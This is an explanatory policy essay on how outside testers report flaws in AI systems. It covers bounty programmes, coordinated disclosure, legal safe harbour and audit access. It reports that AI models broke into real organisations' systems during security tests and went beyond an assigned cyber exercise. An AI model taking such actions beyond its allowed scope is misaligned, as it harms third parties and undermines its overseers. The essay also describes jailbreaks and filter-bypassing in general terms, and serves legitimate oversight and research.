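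Another good argument compares AI with older products. Nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters, as Piao and colleagues point out, and people may be demanding more of AI. The comparison works for a chatbot that polishes a nasty email its user has written, but it works badly for the false medical answer, because the product supplied the false statement and the user had no way of noticing.

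The point about a user's own session also holds only for some flaws. Someone who tricks a chatbot into being rude affects only themselves, but someone who gets its help with a weapon could harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic implicitly accept this by paying for biological jailbreaks, and their private programmes also show how a vendor can make a vague problem testable. Participants get a fixed challenge (Anthropic's is a set of harmful questions), so a submission can be judged by whether it produces detailed answers. A vendor could do something similar for medical errors, with a published set of questions and a maximum error rate.

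Vendors also reasonably ask what difference their product made. An early list of what Google's AI programme covered excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools (Google, 2023). OpenAI's current rules exclude jailbreaks that yield information anyone could easily find with a search engine. This is a sensible limit on rewards for reports of dangerous information, but it is irrelevant to bias or false advice, where the harm comes from people trusting the product.

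The vendors' objection is a persuasive reason not to pay a bounty for every bad answer, because a bounty needs a distinct finding, a first finder and a point at which the vendor can close the case. A vendor can accept a report without any of these. It can count complaints about wrong doses, notice that they rose after an update and investigate, even if it could never "patch" any one answer. Piao and colleagues recommend something similar. They ask vendors to track harmful content through dedicated safety channels and to share data so that outsiders can study the harm, but they do not ask vendors to include all such content in their bounty programmes.

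### Flaws that several vendors share

Many AI flaws are transferable, meaning a technique that works on one model often works on similar ones, probably because the models learn from much of the same material and vendors train them in similar ways. Other flaws spread through the supply chain, since thousands of products run on a few companies' models. The maker of such a product may be unable to repair the model, and someone who finds a flaw may not know which model the product uses.

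Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for handling such flaws in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Finders would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw lies in what a model writes, the report should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. For the false medical answer, a rate such as 30 in 200 attempts would give the vendor a result to reproduce and to compare with later tests.

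Vendors would run reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A finder could report a flaw anonymously and still discuss it with the vendor working on it, which an ordinary company email address does not allow. Vendors would also promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules.

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected, from suppliers of training data to app developers and government agencies. In sensitive cases, the centre would set a delay before the public learns of the flaw. Without such a body, a finder must either tell one vendor, which leaves the others exposed, or contact them all separately. With a centre, however, the slowest vendor may determine how long everyone waits, and a collection of unrepaired flaws from the whole industry would attract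 attackers.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several coordination bodies. The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, in one run by the research organisation MITRE. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with their competitors. Among the experts, those who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive reports wanted details such as the model version and whether the finder had used an app or a programming interface.

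The tool is meant to satisfy both groups. It has six required fields and up to about 30 in total, and it shows only the questions that fit the case. The first question is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the tool blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it produces a report that both people and software can read, and by default it stores nothing. The finder can download the report and do nothing else, or select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and flaw databases.

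FLARE-AI is available as a public demonstration, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. These tests are evidence that people can use FLARE-AI, but not that vendors fix flaws sooner because of it. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research.

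Even with a perfect reporting form, vendors' confidentiality rules would limit the sharing of reports. Under its public bounty, Anthropic asks finders not to tell any third party about a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may, but it promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. A finder could therefore warn OpenAI about a similar flaw in its product straight away, but would need Anthropic's permission before sending the Anthropic report to a shared database.

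The private jailbreak programme is much stricter. Participants need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed the problem. Secrecy is easy to defend for methods of extracting biological weapons information, but universal jailbreaks are also among the flaws most likely to work on a competitor's model, so the competitor's users depend on Anthropic to pass on the warning or let the finder do it.

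### Too many reports

Vendors that widen their programmes also have to review the reports they receive. On 1 October 2026, Google announced that it was suspending new product vulnerability reports to its open-source software bounty until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned in March of a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

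This only partly supports the vendors' caution. The reports concerned ordinary software, and Google kept its AI programme open while encouraging people to submit to its other programmes instead. The burden could still be worse for reports about model behaviour, because anyone can get an odd answer from a chatbot, with or without automated tools, and false reports may be harder to reject. An engineer can often dismiss a false software report by running the supplied code, whereas rejecting a report of biased ranking may take days of statistical work.

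Vendors have responded by asking for more proof and paying more for it. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that nobody has validated. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards and added bonuses for high-quality reports, bringing the maximum to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Higher rewards may attract more careless reports as well as more careful ones, so the demand for proof probably matters more. For model behaviour, the equivalent proof is the failure rate that Longpre and Appel want in every report, together with the prompts and the model version. A vendor can rerun the prompts automatically and discard claims it can't reproduce before an engineer spends time on them.

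Tools like FLARE-AI could increase the number of bad reports, because they let one person send the same report to a dozen organisations at once. Anonymity adds to the problem because a vendor can't recognise an anonymous finder from one report to the next. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI's new scheme pays larger bonuses to finders who reach higher loyalty tiers, which is possible only with that kind of recognition. A lasting pseudonym would let a vendor recognise repeat finders without learning who they are.

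## Safe harbour for testers who act in good faith

People who report flaws in AI systems may want to stay anonymous because they found the flaws by breaking the vendor's usage policy, for example by asking a chatbot to help track an ex-partner. The vendor could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that removes these risks for testers who meet stated conditions.

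Legal safe harbour protects testers from lawsuits, and technical safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts. A vendor can offer either without the other. One that promises only not to sue can still end the research by closing the tester's account. When a vendor promises only to leave accounts open, researchers can still be sued, so a university's lawyers may tell them not to take the risk.

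Neither promise gives anyone a right of access. A tester with both can only query the model as an ordinary customer would, and the vendor can still withhold its logs and weights, raise its prices or retire the model during a study.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked the major AI developers to adopt both protections. They took the idea from earlier proposals for a safe harbour for researchers who study social media platforms, and argued that AI vendors had even more control over their critics. Search engines work without an account and many social media posts are public, but the leading AI models required an account at the time, and only the user saw the answers. A vendor could therefore stop a researcher's work completely by closing the account.

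One of the 23 authors, the film artist Reid Southen, had already lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced characters from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects, such as researchers choosing milder problems to study, waiting to see what others got away with, or sharing their findings only with friends. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so they are good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

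Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a vendor would protect good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The paper offers two designs for the technical safe harbour. A vendor could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers' accounts to protect, or it could keep suspending accounts but give researchers a transparent way to appeal.

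### Computer-intrusion law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company that suffers enough loss can also sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a licence-plate database by searching it for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to search it. A customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question seems to be in a similar position. But the court left open whether a written rule, as opposed to a technical barrier, can ever limit someone's access.

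Testers face more legal risk when they get access to something that customers are not supposed to see. Someone who tricks a shop's chatbot into showing another customer's address has arguably obtained information without permission. A person who opens a new account after a ban also faces more risk, because the vendor has plainly withdrawn its consent.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under its definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the tester must access the computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use the results "primarily" to promote security or safety.

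Much AI testing fits this definition badly. A recruitment tool's bias against women, unlike a leaked address, is not a security flaw in the usual sense. Longpre and colleagues widened the definition to cover any behaviour that a vendor's usage policy normally forbids, but their wording has no legal force. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations and had pressed the department for guidance on AI. A test made for a lawsuit may also fail the definition, because its main purpose is to win the case.

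Even where the policy applies, it gives testers weak protection. It guides federal prosecutors, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It doesn't stop a state prosecutor from charging a tester under a state hacking law, or a vendor from suing.

### The ban on circumventing technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The best-known examples of such measures are the digital locks on films, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban also covers locks on the software in tractors and medical scanners. Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's permission. Taken literally, that could describe rewording a question until it gets past a chatbot's filter.

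Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to cover other kinds of harmful output too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

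The supporters had to show that section 1201 itself was hindering the researchers. In a letter about its meeting with the Office, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), working with a group of academics, listed technical measures that researchers had run into, including filters that block prompts, limits on how many requests an account can send, and restrictions on outputs.

The Register called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) attributes the researchers' difficulties to other companies' control of the platforms that ran the models. A vendor that disliked a test could enforce its terms of service and close the account, and an exemption from section 1201 would not prevent that. The Librarian then issued regulations based on the Register's recommendation. The regulations took effect on 28 October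 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

This reasoning is persuasive about suspended accounts, but less so about researchers who gave up a project because they feared a section 1201 claim. An exemption would have reassured them even if the claim was weak. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, had supported one for AI research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Copyright Office's general counsel said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply was not within the scope of 1201".

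The refusal still helped researchers, because the Register found that the conduct they had described did not appear to fall under section 1201 at all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the outcome as partly good news for that reason. A vendor that threatens a researcher under section 1201 for rewording a prompt will have to argue against the Copyright Office's finding.

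Judges can still disagree with the Copyright Office, and companies continue to invoke section 1201 against unwelcome uses of their online services. Google sued SerpAPI, which automatically collects Google's search results and supplies them to others. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to refile it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks that, even with this finding, section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. Suppose a camera contains an encrypted face-recognition model. A researcher who owns the camera could rely on the existing exemption for security research to break the encryption and look for ways to hack the device, but probably not to find out whether the model misidentifies black women more often than white men.

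### What the October 2026 notice proposes

The next set of Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office gave notice that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists an existing exemption for good-faith security research but no separate one for research on the behaviour of AI systems.

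The notice does discuss another kind of AI research. Academics at nonprofit institutions are already allowed to bypass the digital locks on e-books and films to analyse large collections of them by computer. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) quotes the Office as saying that this exemption lets them compile training data for AI models. The exemption helps people who build models, but someone testing a company's finished model has to rely on the Register's view that section 1201 does not apply.

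The Office also grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested one for medical devices, into ten classes. As Gayed describes them, six concern captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair, and none of the six would protect AI testers. The first round of comments closes on 7 December 2026. Petitions were due in August, so it is too late to propose anything else in this cycle.

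An exemption offers less security than it appears to. Medical device makers lost a court challenge to the repair exemption on 1 September 2026, but opposition from Philips and several trade groups led the Office to reconsider it from the beginning. Security researchers have relied on their own exemption since 2015 and still receive threats. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) declare under penalty of perjury that software makers have threatened to sue researchers and the journalists who report on them. One of the two professors has received such threats over his work on voting systems.

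### Terms of service

If the Register is right, most testers of AI products face more risk from the vendor's contract than from copyright law. Violating a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, is normally a breach of contract. The vendor can sue, but it would have to prove its losses, which is hard if the tester only asked unpleasant questions. It can close the tester's account more quickly, without going to court.

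Some vendors permit limited testing under conditions taken from software security. When HackerOne launched its framework for AI research in January 2026, CyberScoop quoted an Anthropic policy that lets testers do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One attempt can prove that a chatbot leaks addresses, but measuring how often it gives the wrong dose of a medicine takes many attempts, and a strict reading of the policy could rule out every attempt after the first wrong answer.

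OpenAI has preferred to choose its outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, from those who apply. It then commissions work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. The testers it invites have permission, but everyone else remains under the ordinary terms. Some applicants never hear back, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI improves the chances of getting into its programmes.

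### HackerOne's framework

The framework is a standard promise that any of HackerOne's customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it
- exempt testers from some restrictions in its terms of service
- support a researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

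The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's guidance to its customers, the promise covers unintended outputs and ways around safety features, so a tester does not have to argue that a biased answer is a security flaw.

The guidance also recommends that a safe harbour apply automatically, including to work the tester did before sending a report or accepting any terms. The company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, or withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. The ban on later withdrawal is particularly valuable to researchers, because a company is most likely to want to withdraw protection just after reading an embarrassing result.

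HackerOne's framework is mainly a legal safe harbour. An exemption from some of the terms might stop a company closing an account over a forbidden prompt, but HackerOne's announcement contains no express promise to keep accounts open. Adopting the framework also doesn't change which systems a company's programme covers, so a company could display the framework's badge while leaving its most popular product out of the programme.

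HackerOne's older safe harbour, for security research, is on by default in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. The January announcement did not name any company that had opted in, and it mentioned Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence only as HackerOne customers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Before they start, testers can check whether a company has opted in, because companies that have done so show a badge on their programme page.

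Companies have their own reason to adopt safe harbour. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal personal data, this may count as a data breach under privacy law, and the company might have to report it. HackerOne argues that a clear statement authorising the research may help the company show that no breach took place.

### Telling researchers from misusers

Vendors can object that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers, and that nobody can tell them from real researchers. Parts of this objection are much stronger than others.

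Many safety tests look exactly like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will help to make a nerve agent may type the same words as someone who wants to make one. Other tests look nothing like misuse, such as sending a recruitment tool a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name, but the vendor's software might still suspend the account for automated use.

Misusers would certainly claim to be researchers if the claim alone protected them. A safe harbour can make this harder by protecting only people who keep records of their tests, report what they find and don't pass dangerous output to anyone else. Someone who wants a weapon has little reason to send the vendor a report explaining how the safeguards failed. Bans also affect researchers more than criminals, because researchers who publish under their own names can't open another account under a false name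 as easily as a criminal can.

A vendor often can't tell a researcher from a misuser during a test. This hardly matters for legal safe harbour, because a vendor considering a lawsuit has months to find out what the person did with the results. Technical safe harbour is riskier, because leaving the account open until a report arrives gives a misuser more attempts, and one success may be enough to cause harm. Vendors therefore have good reason not to promise every self-described researcher an account that stays open whatever they ask about weapons, though the objection is a poor reason to refuse legal safe harbour.

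One way to limit the damage is to judge good faith afterwards, from the tester's records and conduct. But testers then learn whether they are protected only when it is too late to change their methods. Opponents can also use a safe harbour's conditions to pressure researchers. Universities that rely on the section 1201 exemption for analysing books and films must answer reasonable questions about their security from copyright owners. During the 2024 proceeding, some opponents of a wider exemption sent researchers letters asking such questions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the NTIA found the letters' "timing, targeting, and tenor" disturbing, and the Register shared its concerns.

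Alternatively, the vendor could suspend a suspicious account immediately and let an independent reviewer decide any appeal. The vendor's safety system would keep working, and a genuine researcher would lose some days instead of the whole project. But somebody would have to pay the reviewers, who would need specialist knowledge and have to read dangerous prompts. People who misuse the system could appeal too. The number of invalid reports that led Google to suspend part of its bug bounty suggests that appeals could pile up quickly.

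Registration avoids the guesswork because a university or nonprofit vouches for researchers before they begin, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, and the vendor protects their accounts. This suits the most dangerous subjects, where a vendor can't wait to see what a tester does. It works badly for freelance journalists and hobbyists unless some organisation will vouch for them. It also lets the vendor see which accounts belong to testers. The vendor might then treat those accounts differently, perhaps by relaxing a filter to be helpful, so researchers who want to test the product ordinary customers get need ordinary accounts.

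A vendor could treat different kinds of tests differently. For example, it could require registration for tests involving weapons, but tell its staff not to suspend accounts over tests of bias or medical accuracy, whose results would be of little use to a criminal.

Vendors can also exempt research from individual rules. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models since 12 November 2026, but exempts research. Without that exemption, the rule would prohibit experiments on how models respond to abuse, because the researcher has to abuse the model. Exempting an activity is fairer than exempting people with particular jobs, since hobbyists can do research as well as professors can. However, someone at the company still has to recognise research from an unpleasant transcript alone.

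### Who decides, and whom a promise binds

Under HackerOne's guidance, the company and the tester should try to agree on whether the research was done in good faith. If they can't, they should turn to common standards and best practices, but the guidance doesn't specify who should apply them. In practice the company decides first, because it controls the tester's account and chooses whether to sue. A judge could overrule the company, but only if the tester can afford to fight the case.

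A vendor's promise also works better against some threats than others.

| Threat to the tester | Who can carry it out | Effect of the vendor's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the account | The vendor | None, unless the promise covers accounts |
| A lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | The vendor | Should prevent it |
| A lawsuit under the CFAA or section 1201 | The vendor, or someone else whose computer or copyrighted work the test involved | Binds the vendor only |
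| A criminal charge | Prosecutors | Does not bind them, but makes it hard to prove that the access was unauthorised |

Third parties are a bigger problem for AI than the table suggests, because a deployed system often belongs to several companies. If a hospital builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's vendor can authorise tests of the model but not of the hospital's website, and the hospital can't waive the vendor's terms. A tester might need promises from both. HackerOne's adopters agree to support researchers against claims by others, but it's unclear from the announcement whether that means paying for a lawyer or just writing a letter. Longpre and colleagues used a stronger word, "indemnifying", which normally means covering someone's losses.

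Only legislation can reliably bind prosecutors and third parties. Since 2023 Belgian law has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission. They must not intend harm, must do no more than is necessary to confirm the flaw, and must report it promptly to the owner and to the national cybersecurity centre. Testers therefore don't depend on the vendor's goodwill, but they need the centre's consent to publish the flaw, a condition journalists would find hard to accept. Because the law covers security flaws, it would probably protect the person who got the shop's chatbot to reveal an address, but not the one who showed that the recruitment tool ranked women lower.

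## What queries, logs, internals and weights can each show

Safe harbour lets a tester keep querying an AI system, but querying cannot reveal everything about it. The claim that query access is too little for a rigorous audit goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Vendors had argued the opposite. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example.

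### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues call query access "black-box" access, a term from software testing. "White-box" access lets a tester see everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and train it further. They add "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the vendor's own test results.

A major objection to queries is that an AI system accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Even when they guess well, they can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose of a medicine in one of every thousand answers to a question, on average, someone who asks it 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing the error.

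A tester who can only send queries also can't study the model separately from its filter, so a model that would readily give dangerous advice looks the same as a safe one while the filter works. A vendor that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the fault that caused the wrong answers.

Someone with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training suppressed but did not remove. Interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, might reveal that a recruitment tool infers applicants' sex from their hobbies, but this would not prove that the tool used the information to rank a particular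 woman lower.

These are good reasons to expect deeper access to uncover more. But Casper and colleagues reviewed testing methods and did not run an experiment comparing auditors with different access to the same product, so their paper doesn't show how often deeper access would change an audit's conclusion.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the results come from the actual system and are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Queries also let an auditor test cases that have not yet come up, with less risk to the vendor's secrets than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient. The remaining dispute is over which questions justify the risk of deeper access.

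| Access | What it can answer | What it cannot establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | What the system does with a given input now | How an earlier version behaved, why it gave an answer, or that no bad answers exist | Little beyond the answers, though a rival can use enough of them to imitate the model |
| Output logs | What the system told real people | Why it did so, or what it would have told someone else | Users' private conversations |
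| Hidden probabilities and activations | How likely a different answer was, and what information the model had picked up | What the vendor knew, or a full explanation of the answer | Details that make the model easier to copy |
| Weights | What the model could do if someone attacked or retrained it | What the instructions, filters and routing did | The whole model, if anyone takes a copy |
| Documents and training data | What the vendor intended, tested and knew | How the finished system behaves | Trade secrets, staff messages and personal data |

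Suppose a chatbot told someone to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The log proves that it did. Queries to today's product can show whether it still makes the mistake, and queries to a snapshot of the old version can show how often that version made it. The model's hidden probabilities might show that the correct dose was almost as likely, which would suggest that chance played a large part in the error. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another, but only the vendor's documents, not the model's weights, can show whether its staff had seen the problem and released the product anyway.

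### Which system did the tester query?

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers asked questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

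Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Businesses use this interface to build their own products on the model, and it leaves out some of what Anthropic adds in its own app, such as system instructions. The nonprofit says it got comparable results from the web version.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because most voters who ask Claude about a deadline will use the app. If the app's instructions direct them to an election office, a test that bypasses those instructions will make Claude look worse than it is. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been off, and it could easily have put the same questions to its own app and published the difference. The result also matters to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, which may lack the app's safeguards too. The nonprofit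 could strengthen its reply by sending identical questions through the app and its original test route on the same days, then publishing the answers.

An older test shows why the timing matters. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* compared ChatGPT's answer to "Where do I vote in 19121?" with the developer version's answer from January. The developer version had recommended vote.org, which the outlet's experts rated inaccurate because it is not an official source. ChatGPT named a government website and gave a valid phone number. The interface may explain the difference, but OpenAI could also have updated the model in between. Proof News had already sent the companies the questions as examples of ones their models had got wrong, so OpenAI may have corrected just those answers.

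Routing creates a similar problem within a single product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A tester who asked dangerous questions might have received the weaker model's answers and underestimated Fable 5's ability in that subject, or attributed the weaker model's mistakes to Fable 5. Unless the product announces the switch, a tester can't reliably detect it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging from output alone is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

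The weaker model's answer is the right evidence for a tester who wants to know what an ordinary customer can get from Fable 5, but it doesn't show what the stronger model would do for someone who got past the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute chose to leave internet access on and to run the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with products like Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

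That is a serious finding about the model, but it doesn't show how often Fable 5 would do the same for a customer. The misbehaviour was visible in the transcripts, so queries were enough to find it without examining the activations. But the institute needed to query a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which ordinary customers don't have. For some questions, that version may be more useful than access to the internals, and a vendor can provide it without handing over any weights.

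Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. For a chatbot test, that means recording at least the date, the interface, the model version, any instructions, and whether the safeguards were on. The date matters because changes to the system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* warns.

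### What logs add, and what a search can miss

The voting test measured how often the products gave wrong answers but not how many voters had asked such questions. Only the vendors' logs can supply that number. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The second figure is a rough estimate because it represents at most about 25 conversations in the sample, but it is good evidence that such requests were rare that week.

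An outside tester could not have produced these figures, and can't check them because Anthropic holds the logs and chose the categories. The figures also don't measure how many people received a wrong answer. To count them, someone would have to read the conversations about voting and compare each answer with the rules in that voter's state.

A developer can miss incidents recorded in its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found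 those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is reassuring, although a model from the same family as those under investigation did much of the reading. The fourth incident came to light because an outside organisation was going to receive the records, which is a practical reason to let outsiders ask for logs even when the vendor has already searched them honestly.

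### Why weights are not like source code

Experts can read source code, the text that programmers write, on a locked computer with no internet connection and print the few pages that matter. If a line subtracts ten points from the score of every applicant over 60, an expert can point to it and explain what it does.

A large model's weights are much harder to examine this way. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills 200 gigabytes. Printing the weights at 500 to a page would take 200 million pages. Reading them would explain almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning on its own, so an expert has to run the model to learn how it behaves. The weights also fit on a portable drive, and anyone who copied them would have the developer's product.

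An expert could read the training code, understand every step, and still not know how the finished model behaves, because nearly identical training procedures can produce different systems, as Cen and colleagues point out.

Nobody can read the weights of a large model like source code, but it does not follow that outsiders cannot examine the model at all, which is the claim vendors sometimes need. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model through an interface that stops them from copying the parameters. In their comparison, testers with this access can use every technique that full access allows, including fine-tuning and the study of activations. Someone still has to check what leaves the machine, since a tester who could export unlimited results might rebuild part of the model from them.

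Much of a deployed system is also outside the weights, including routing software, which is ordinary code, and system instructions, which are usually in plain English. Someone who believes that a careless instruction caused the harm can ask to read the instructions without requesting access to the model. Some disputed models are also small. A loan-scoring tool might multiply a dozen facts about the applicant by a dozen weights, and an expert could learn a great deal from a one-page printout of those weights.

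A tester can run an open-weight model, retrain it and study its activations. The vendor can't plausibly call the weights secret, though its training data and methods may be. The tester's main difficulty is proving that a product uses the public version, because the business deploying it may have fine-tuned its copy. The business can settle this by computing a hash of its weights file, a short fingerprint that will match the public version's only if the files are identical. If they differ, the tester needs the modified weights, and those may be secret.

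Testers can also use open models to study closed ones, by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues list these transfer-based attacks among the techniques that need only query access. A failure in the open model suggests where to look in the closed one, but the tester has to reproduce it there before it counts as evidence about the closed model.

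### Inspection without a copy

In the simplest form of supervised inspection, the vendor runs a snapshot of the model on its own computers and gives the tester an account. The technology is mature because vendors already serve customers this way. To reproduce what a user saw, the vendor must also restore the instructions, filters and settings in use at the time. The tester has to trust that the snapshot is the right one, and the vendor can see every question unless the two sides agree otherwise.

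Testers can also work at the vendor's offices, on its machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that some members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material only on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms, and METR has now worked this way at Anthropic. The main drawback is cost. A research institute may be able to spare several experts for weeks, but a person suing over a chatbot's medical advice usually can't pay for that.

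A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from seeing or altering what runs there. The processor can issue a signed statement identifying the software inside. In principle, a vendor could load its weights and a tester could load confidential questions, and neither would see the other's material. Cloud companies already rent out such hardware, including for AI, but researchers have broken the security of several designs. There is also little record of opponents in a dispute using enclaves to inspect a large model.

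A neutral host would hold a copy of the model and run tests for both sides. The tester would not have to trust the vendor's computers or show the vendor its questions. Escrow companies have long kept copies of source code for customers in case a supplier goes out of business, but storing a leading model is a much bigger responsibility because it requires powerful computers and security as good as the vendor's. A neutral host would be practical now for small models, but for the largest it is closer to a proposal than an established service.

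*Frontier AI Auditing* also mentions using AI to analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could, for example, receive a summary of a million internal messages without reading any of them. But the auditor would have to trust the summary, and would see no sign if the model had overlooked an important message.

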